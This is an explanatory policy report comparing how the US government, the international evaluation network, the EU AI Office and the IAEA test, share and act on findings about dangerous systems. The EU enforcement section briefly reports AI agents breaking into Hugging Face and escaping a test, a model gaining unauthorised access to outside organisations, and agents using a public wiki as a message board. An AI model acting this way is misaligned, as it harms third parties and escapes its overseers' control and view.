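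These changes would be an improvement, especially the published criteria, which would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. But the assessors would be less independent than they first appear, because they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical mistake, but they would be poorly placed to tell the public that the agency had ignored a warning. The order also does not mention biology, and the proposals would not change that.

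### How Washington stopped a release anyway

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory clearance, the administration used export controls to stop the use of a frontier model. It had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. When that failed, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). An official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

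The US government told Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). By September the company was offering their successors.

Anthropic disputed the reason. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2026), it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way round the model's safeguards. It reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and concluded that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The administration may have had better evidence that it couldn't share. Without a published test or threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it did, and even Anthropic could not be sure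 which report the order was based on.

The order also affected allies. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that export control was poorly suited to the purpose because it kept foreign governments from using the models when those governments were supposed to be strengthening their cyber defences.

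The administration has also used pressure without a formal order. It asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, and by July it was dictating which companies could use new frontier models, according to people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases, which may be strictly true, but a company that has seen a rival's best product taken off the market over a weekend will find a "voluntary" request hard to refuse. The United States can therefore delay a release, even though CAISI cannot and the executive order does not provide for it, but it has no known rule for when a test result should lead to a delay.

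### The Network and its guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed the name at their meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

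The new name reflects a narrower purpose. The members now concentrate on the science of measurement and leave each government to decide how much risk to accept. This makes it easier for governments with very different views on regulation to stay in the group. Members still bring their own interests. For example, NIST (2026) says that CAISI, which hosted the San Diego meeting, will keep advocating for US interests in the Network as well as for good measurement.

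In a joint exercise published in July 2025, member institutes led by Britain, Singapore and Japan tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The purpose was to develop better shared methods, which is useful before any country relies on another's results but is different from a joint ruling on whether a model is safe to sell.

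Language differences complicate shared tests. AISI reports that the members agreed in San Diego to consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language, so a good test result in London may not hold in Nairobi. The members could not agree on how flexible a common template for reports should be.

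The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guide. They also published separate papers on questions the guide left open, and the AI Security Institute summarised these papers in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. France's institute advised testers with little money to ask first what decision the test will inform and what result would change it. That advice is useful to well-funded institutes too, because a test that cannot change a decision wastes some of the few days available before a release.

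The guide covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out studies of how much a model helps a novice, tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and the interpretation of results. These are large omissions for anyone judging how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's biology decisions, for instance, relied heavily on experts' ratings.

### Why two institutes report different scores

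Even with automated tests, two competent institutes can report very different scores for the same model. In a hypothetical example, Institutes X and Y use the same 100 questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. The model always answers 40 of them correctly, gets another 30 right about half the time, and never solves the remaining 30. With one attempt per question, it should score about 55 (40 plus half of 30).

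Institute X wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It tests a version that doesn't refuse, allows three attempts at each question, and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model gets a question right half the time, its chance of failing all three attempts is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The model should therefore solve seven-eighths of those 30 questions, about 26, and score 66 in all.

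Institute Y wants to know what a customer gets from a single request, so it tests the public product. The product's filters block a fifth of the questions, spread evenly over the easy and hard ones, which lowers the score from 55 to 44. Y also grades more strictly than X, which accepts an answer that identifies what went wrong. Y requires the right remedy as well, and a quarter of the answers that X would accept don't give it, so Y reports a score of 33.

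| Choice | Institute X | X's score | Institute Y | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | One attempt, no refusals, X's grader | 55 | One attempt, no refusals, X's grader | 55 |
| Attempts | Three, and one success is enough | 66 | One | 55 |
| Safeguards | Off | 66 | On, blocking a fifth of questions | 44 |
| Grading | The cause is enough | 66 | The remedy too, failing a quarter of answers | 33 |

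If the two governments had agreed on a threshold of 50, one institute would have reported that the model had crossed it and the other that it had not, even though neither made a mistake.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that grading should always be the same, while the way testers draw out answers may vary with the purpose of the test. Under this guidance, the institutes would first grade Y's answers by X's criteria, which raises Y's score from 33 to 44. The filters account for another 11 points and the extra attempts for the last 11. The filters and extra attempts reflect different questions about the model, so the institutes should report both scores and explain what each one measures.

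To explain a disagreement, both institutes must have kept the full answers, the exact version of the model and the settings, and each must let the other see them. Sharing these records may be difficult in biology. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, another of the Network's companion papers, argues that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result, but accepts that they should withhold dangerous details. Institutes are therefore often least willing to send abroad the records that would explain a disagreement.

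Chance can also produce a gap between the institutes' scores. If each institute drew its own 100 questions from a larger collection and used identical methods, a score of 55 would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so one could report 50 and the other 60 by chance alone. Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model, because some hosts run compressed versions that perform worse.

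Good practice can increase the margin of error. The guide advises testers to adjust their prompts on most of the questions and keep a separate 20 to 30% for the final score, so that they don't report a score on questions they used for tuning. With a bank of 100 questions, an institute that followed this advice might base its result on only 25, and the margin would double to about 20 points. Large question banks solve this problem, but questions about dangerous biology have to be written by experts and kept secret to remain useful.

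### Whether mutual recognition could replace a new body

Under mutual recognition, one country would accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests, as countries do for many manufactured goods. If this worked for frontier models, governments might avoid the expense and years of negotiation that a new international agency would require.

Having one institute test each model on behalf of all would save time, since ten institutes cannot each have a month with a model before its release. Fewer people would handle a version without safeguards. Countries with small institutes could specialise, and those with none could use the results for free. Other governments' interest in AISI's work on Mythos suggests that they would value a good test by another country's institute.

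Recognising another institute's evaluation would be harder than recognising a toaster's certificate, which shows that the toaster meets a standard. AISI and CAISI have no power to license a model, and the Network has set no level of danger at which its members must act. A government that accepted Institute X's score of 66 would still have to decide whether 66 was too high, and whether to give more weight to that score or to Institute Y's 33.

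It would also have to trust a result it might not be allowed to examine. Four of the Network's members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and routinely share secrets. The other six are outside the alliance, and even a close ally has no right to results from the NSA's classified benchmark. A summary such as "no serious concern" is hard to rely on if the reader doesn't know which threat the testers were testing for.

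Mutual recognition would also make these countries more dependent on Washington. Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, so the American government would often be assessing firms it wants to succeed. It has also shown that it can keep a foreign tester out with a request. It could use the same pressure to hold back a result or delay it until after a launch. An independent test is most valuable when a country doubts the official assessment, and recognition would discourage countries from keeping the ability to run one.

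Most countries would have no say in this arrangement. Even if all 27 EU states count as members, the Network covers only 35 of the 193 UN members. China, which produces the best downloadable models, is outside it. Countries without an institute might be better off with another country's test results than with none, but they could not question the testers or ask for a test in their own languages.

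Mutual recognition could replace part of a new body's work. The network's members could start now with automated tests of downloadable models, where access is free and anyone can check the result. For dangerous abilities in closed models, they would need common grading, a group of people cleared to read the full records, and a promise from the United States not to cut off access. They would also need an agreed response to a bad result. Negotiating all of this would already mean negotiating most of an international body.

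### The example finding in the institutes' hands

Suppose country A is the United States and CAISI makes the example finding about biological weapons. Its agreements with developers cover biology, so it could have run the test if this developer had signed one. It would tell the company and could alert other agencies. The finding would not make the product a covered frontier model under the June order, whose process considers only cyber ability. CAISI could not stop the sale, but the administration could press the company to wait or send it another export-control letter. That might cut off customers in country C before their government had seen any evidence. An order limited to foreign nationals would also leave the model available to an American who wanted to make a weapon.

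If Britain were country C, AISI might make the same discovery, provided that the company had given it access and the White House had not objected. The prime minister could know within a day. Ministers could ask the company for better filters, and AISI could test whether they worked. AISI has no power over the product, so if the company refused, the government would have to look for that power elsewhere.

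Country B, which hosts the computers, might learn of the finding through the Network if it were a member and one of the institutes chose to tell it. The Network's guide covers how to run a test but has no procedure for alerting other governments to an alarming result. A government outside the Network would probably have to wait for someone to publish the finding.

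## The EU AI Office: a multinational evaluator with legal powers

The EU AI Office can demand access to a frontier model on behalf of 27 countries, and a company that refuses risks a fine. AISI and CAISI have no such power. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Commission takes the most serious decisions, such as ordering a model off the market. These powers come from the EU's AI Act, not from its membership in the Network.

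The Act took effect in stages. Developers' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments made in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change the duties for general-purpose models, the power to evaluate those models, or the fines.

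### Which models, and what their developers must do

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties fall on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to cause harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models because of their test results, number of users or access to tools, and can change the threshold as the technology advances, according to its question-and-answer page.

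Training compute only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, but a company knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so the Office can know about the model well before its release.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a model before it goes on sale.

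### What the Code of Practice asks about outside evaluators

The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

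Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model for systemic risks. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, they should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also should not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find.

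This is more than any American state requires, but the company still chooses the evaluators. Signatories send the Office a full report on each model but need to publish only a summary, and only if one is necessary. Anthropic is a signatory, yet the LessWrong reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no published outside assessment of the model's biological risk. The Office may have received one that the public hasn't seen, or Anthropic may have relied on an exception. The July amendments require the Commission to publish its view of whether the Code is adequate, which could show how strictly it interprets these clauses.

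### From a question to a recall

An investigation normally starts with a request for documents. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online text), the Commission may ask for the records that a developer has to keep and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

The Office can also act on a warning from its scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission has appointed. *Article 90* lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires a majority of the panel's members, 31 if all seats are filled, to support an alert. The Office then has two weeks to start an investigation or close the matter.

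Requiring a majority vote for an alert protects companies from a single alarmed expert, but a majority may be hard to reach. If a panel member working on a case wants documents from a company, a third of the panel must support the request and the Office must agree to it. Only that member and two colleagues may then read the documents, so the other 57 members would apparently have to vote on the alert without seeing them.

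*Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model when the company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules, which go further than anything METR or AISI can insist on. The Commission may demand the weights, the source code, the servers, and the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state as it runs. Its testers may have as much access as the company's own employees.

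The Commission can also require the company to stop logging what the testers do. This should prevent the company from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before appointing them, it must consider any ties of ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. The rules don't automatically exclude an expert with a recent contract, which is probably sensible, because few people know how to test frontier models and many of them have worked with the models' developers.

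If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, *Article 93* lets the Commission require the company to reduce it. The Commission may also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Office can talk to the company first, and if the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The article calls all these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

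In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. To do so, there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the company must appear to have broken the Act. The second condition could be hard to meet if a developer has done every required test and filed every required report but its model is still dangerous. The Commission would then have to argue that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce the risk.

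*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet's maximum would exceed €9 billion. The same maximum applies to refusing access, giving misleading answers and ignoring a measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for the first two, which the article does not contain. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

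Since the July amendments, the Office has had stronger powers over some products than over the models inside them. When a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office can generally search the company's premises in the EU, question its staff and impose daily penalties for delay. The articles on models do not give the Office power to search premises.

### Who may see the results

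*Article 78*, the Act's main rule on confidentiality (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion protects the company, but it could make it impossible to explain later why another institute got a different score.

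| Who | What they may learn |
|---|---|
| The AI Office and the experts it appoints | Whatever the evaluation requires, under a duty of secrecy |
| The scientific panel | Its own evidence; company documents go only to the member in charge of a task and two colleagues |
| Member states | Through the AI Board, that the Office plans to evaluate a model and what measures follow |
| Governments outside the EU | Confidential information, if their regulators have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state, which may then choose to share it |
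| The public | The panel's opinions with secrets removed, and whatever the Commission or the company decides to publish |

The rule on foreign governments would suit a country with an AI regulator, but AISI is not one, so the Commission might have to deal with another British authority instead. Sharing is optional in any case, so a foreign government can't count on a warning.

The public has weaker rights to information about models than about products. The July amendments require the Office to publish its main enforcement decisions about products that a company builds on its own model. The articles on evaluating models and fining their developers include no such requirement, so the Commission could investigate a frontier model and accept the company's promises without publishing the test results.

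### The first months of enforcement

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn what a company's own reports leave out.

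*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received these requests. They went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

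By mid-October the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. If the answers are also insufficient, the Office will have one of the two grounds for evaluating the models itself.

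The incidents also tested the duty to report. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story saying that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the post. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when that report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

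The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Meanwhile, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Up to mid-October, though, the AI Office had reportedly used its own powers only to request information.

### Can the Office do the job?

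The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments promise the Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can hire outside experts and use a developer's own servers, so it doesn't need to match the developer's staff, but it needs enough skilled people to notice when a company's answer is evasive and to decide which of several new models to test first.

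Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, which raises doubts about whether the Office can enforce its decisions. Companies arrange their operations across borders to reduce regulation, but the Act's broad scope limits this (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A company that earns billions in Europe has a good reason to obey even if it has few assets there. A developer that earns little in Europe and releases its weights for anyone to download has much less reason. The Commission could tell European companies to stop offering the model, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

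Models that never reach the EU market are a more serious gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models in research or development before they go on the market. A model can do harm before it is sold, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Code partly closes the gap, because signatories agree to assess risks during development as well as at release. This commitment helps with models bound for the European market, but not with those a company keeps for its own use, such as the two that Anthropic has no plans to release publicly.

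The US government could also obstruct the Office. If the Office had been demanding access to Anthropic's newest models under Article 92 when the American export order of June 2026 arrived, Anthropic would have had to disobey one or the other. It would probably have disobeyed the Office, since American officials can reach its staff, offices and computers. The Act allows a fine only if a company refuses "intentionally or negligently", and Anthropic could have argued that it had done neither.

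Trade gives the United States further leverage. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission both enforces the Act and negotiates trade for the EU, so it may be tempted to go easy on a developer in return for lower tariffs. Its record with social media suggests that it might eventually punish a developer, but so slowly that several frontier models would have been released and replaced by then. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 under the EU's law on online platforms and fined the company €120 million two years later.

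### The example finding in the AI Office's hands

Suppose the product is on sale in Portugal (country C) and the company in country A has signed the Code. If the company makes the finding itself, it has to reduce the risk and describe the finding in a report that should reach the Office by the time the product goes on sale. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much help to a novice is too much, so the company applies its own threshold first, though the Office can disagree and demand access.

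If a university laboratory makes the finding after release, it can report the result to the panel. An alert and a test of ordinary length would take about six weeks, plus any time spent arguing over access. The testers could use the version without refusals, which would answer the company's usual objection that the laboratory had misjudged the model. The Commission would then probably accept a binding promise of better filters. If it ordered a withdrawal instead, the order would apply in all 27 member states, including those that have never tested a model.

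Customers in country A and the person in a fourth country who wants to make the weapon could keep using the product. If country B, which has the data centre, is outside the EU, its government may learn nothing unless it has a confidentiality arrangement and the Commission chooses to use it. If country B is in the EU but the company sells the model only elsewhere, the Office has no clear power over the model, even though the computers that trained it are in the EU.

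## How the IAEA inspects, keeps information and reports violations

The IAEA deals with governments, mainly those that have promised not to make nuclear weapons, whereas the EU AI Office has power over companies. OpenAI and Guterres named the IAEA in 2023 as a possible model for overseeing AI. Its inspectors are good at checking whether uranium or plutonium that a government has declared is still there. They have a worse record of finding material that a government has hidden, and when they discover a violation, other bodies have to decide what to do about it.

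### Where its authority comes from

States founded the IAEA in 1957 under a treaty called the Statute. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves nuclear material, but only as far as that access is relevant to an arrangement the state has accepted. A country can therefore belong to the IAEA without opening all its plants to inspection.

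The main obligation comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. "Safeguards" are the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. The model text for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities and gives the IAEA both the right and the duty to check that material.

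The same text also protects the state. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. The state can turn down individual inspectors, send officials to accompany the ones it accepts, and require them to read especially sensitive plans on its own premises. On routine visits, inspectors may enter only the agreed "strategic points" in a plant. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

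Since 1997, states have also been able to accept an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the agreement. States that accept it must report on much more, including uranium mines and some kinds of nuclear waste, and let inspectors into more places, often at a day's notice. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force in 2024.

### One inspection cycle

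The cycle starts when a state with a new agreement declares all its nuclear material in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also describes the design of each plant. Under the original rules, a state had to give preliminary details of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Since 1992, the IAEA has asked states to supply these details as soon as they decide to build.

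The IAEA then divides each plant into material balance areas, zones in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator keeps records for each area, and the state reports changes in the stock every month in which they occur. From time to time the plant measures everything it holds, and the state compares the result with the books:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

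A hypothetical plant that processes plutonium might report these figures for a year:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured | 100 |
| Additions | 800 |
| Removals | 790 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 110 |
| Closing stock, measured | 107 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

Three kilograms of plutonium seem to be missing. The IAEA compares such gaps with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so the gap is less than half of a significant quantity. Some gap is normal because plutonium sticks to pipes and no instrument is perfect, so inspectors need to know how large a gap measurement errors alone could produce.

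Suppose errors at this plant follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they will question any gap above about 3.3 kg, so the 3 kg gap will pass. If someone had stolen 8 kg, the inspectors would have a 99% chance of noticing. At a plant ten times the size with equally precise instruments, the standard deviation would be 20 kg and the alarm level about 33 kg. Inspectors would then have only about an 11% chance of noticing that 8 kg was missing.

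Bookkeeping alone is therefore too weak for a very large plant. Taking stock more often helps detect a sudden theft, but someone who removes a few hundred grams a month may still go unnoticed. So inspectors also use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras to record whether anyone has moved one.

During an inspection, IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, test the instruments and take their own measurements. A plant that handles plutonium usually gets at least 24 hours' notice and most others get a week, though some routine visits come without warning. The yearly limit is 50 inspector-days for a reactor and at least 450 for a plant that handles large amounts of plutonium.

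Since inspectors cannot measure everything, they choose items at random. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief who wants 8 kg can empty four of them. Inspectors would have to check 87 containers for a 90% chance of finding an empty one. If the thief took 40 grams from every container instead, weighing any one precisely enough would reveal the loss. Inspectors therefore make rough checks on many items and precise ones on a few.

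Inspectors also take duplicates of the plant's own samples for laboratory analysis, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. If they found a few particles of highly enriched uranium in a building where the state had reported none, the state would have to explain them.

IAEA analysts in Vienna evaluate the state as a whole. They work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb and plan inspections around them. A country with an enrichment plant has more such routes than one with a single research reactor. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, analysts also consider the state's technical abilities, how well it keeps its accounts, how far it cooperates and the IAEA's past experience there. They combine the inspection results with other evidence, such as trade records and satellite images.

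The IAEA ends the cycle with a yearly conclusion about each state. The best result is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities, which is available only to states with an Additional Protocol. The IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states in 2024. For another 61 states with a protocol, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states without a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

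The IAEA drew no conclusion for 15 states with very little nuclear material. These states still use an old exemption from inspections, and the IAEA decided that after so many years it could no longer draw conclusions about them. Three other members of the NPT had no comprehensive agreement in force. Even the broader conclusion means only that a thorough search found no sign of hidden material.

### Who sees the results

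The IAEA tells the inspected state the results of its inspections and the conclusions for each material balance area. Under the model agreement, it may not give anything it learns through safeguards to any other state, organisation or person. Staff may still receive the information they need for their work, and the Board of Governors may receive specific details as far as the IAEA's duties require. The Statute also forbids staff to disclose secrets or take instructions from any government.

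The Board consists of 35 governments. The outgoing Board gives some seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects 22 others by region. The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff under a director general, sends the Board regular reports on contested cases such as Iran. The public gets a yearly statement of the conclusions. The IAEA can publish summary figures on a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

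A government worried about a neighbour's plutonium plant can therefore read the IAEA's conclusion about the neighbour but not the accounts behind it. The most politically important reports are less secret than the rules suggest. On 13 November 2026, for example, the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and Reuters and the Associated Press described its contents the same day.

### From a violation to the Security Council

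Inspectors report a suspected violation to the director general, who must pass it on to the Board. The Board decides by simple majority whether the state has broken its agreement. It can also act without proof of a bomb programme if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Before acting on that finding, the Board must give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

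If inspectors need to go beyond the agreed places, they can ask for a special inspection, but the state has to agree to the extra access. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to allow it. If the state still refuses, its refusal adds to the evidence against it, but the inspectors cannot enter.

After finding a violation, the Board calls on the state to correct it and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of material or equipment that the IAEA or its members supplied. Members can suspend a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds vote. The IAEA cannot close a plant or seize uranium. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

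### Iraq and the undeclared programme

Before 1991, Iraq was a member of the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the fuel for its research reactors and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors could enter only the agreed points where Iraq had declared material, so they did not inspect those buildings.

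After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go wherever they wanted and to destroy what they found. They uncovered the enrichment programme within months. They also learned that Iraq had begun preparing to use the safeguarded reactor fuel for a weapon after invading Kuwait. Iraq might have removed the fuel between two visits, so even the declared material was less secure than it had appeared from the accounts.

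Iraq's case led to most of the changes described above. In 1993 the IAEA started a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which produced the Additional Protocol in 1997. An IAEA booklet on the reforms describes the new aim as credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities". But the protocol is voluntary, and a state planning a secret programme has strong reason not to sign it.

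### Syria and the bombed reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States didn't tell the IAEA until April 2008 that the building had been a nearly completed nuclear reactor. Syria should have declared the reactor when it decided to build it. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. Samples from the site contained particles of processed uranium that Syria's declared stock couldn't explain.

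Syria refused further visits to the site. The IAEA never asked for a special inspection, perhaps because a refusal would have exposed how little the agency could do. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Board found Syria in violation by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported the country to the Security Council. Russia and China had voted against the finding, and the Council took no action.

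The IAEA got better access in Syria only after President Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities agreed to cooperate. Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) mentions renewed inspection efforts in October 2025, 18 years after the reactor was bombed. The IAEA had not detected the reactor before the bombing, and two governments with good intelligence knew about it but did not tell the inspectors until it had been destroyed.

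### Iran up to the present

In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. The Board found a violation in September 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006, because many members wanted to give diplomacy more time. The Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, starting at the end of 2006.

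Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted unusually close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still count the uranium at declared plants, but they knew less and less about nuclear activity elsewhere in the country.

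At the Board's request, the director general, Rafael Grossi, gave a full account of the unresolved questions in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He told the Board that without Iran's help the IAEA could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in violation. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the bombing.

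Access recovered a little in the autumn. Grossi reported in November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board noted that the Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions were also back in effect by then. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

By June, the IAEA was describing itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim peace accord between Washington and Tehran that month gave inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to let them in, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors,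 IAEA chief says* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant access immediately and said it was legally obliged to do so, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

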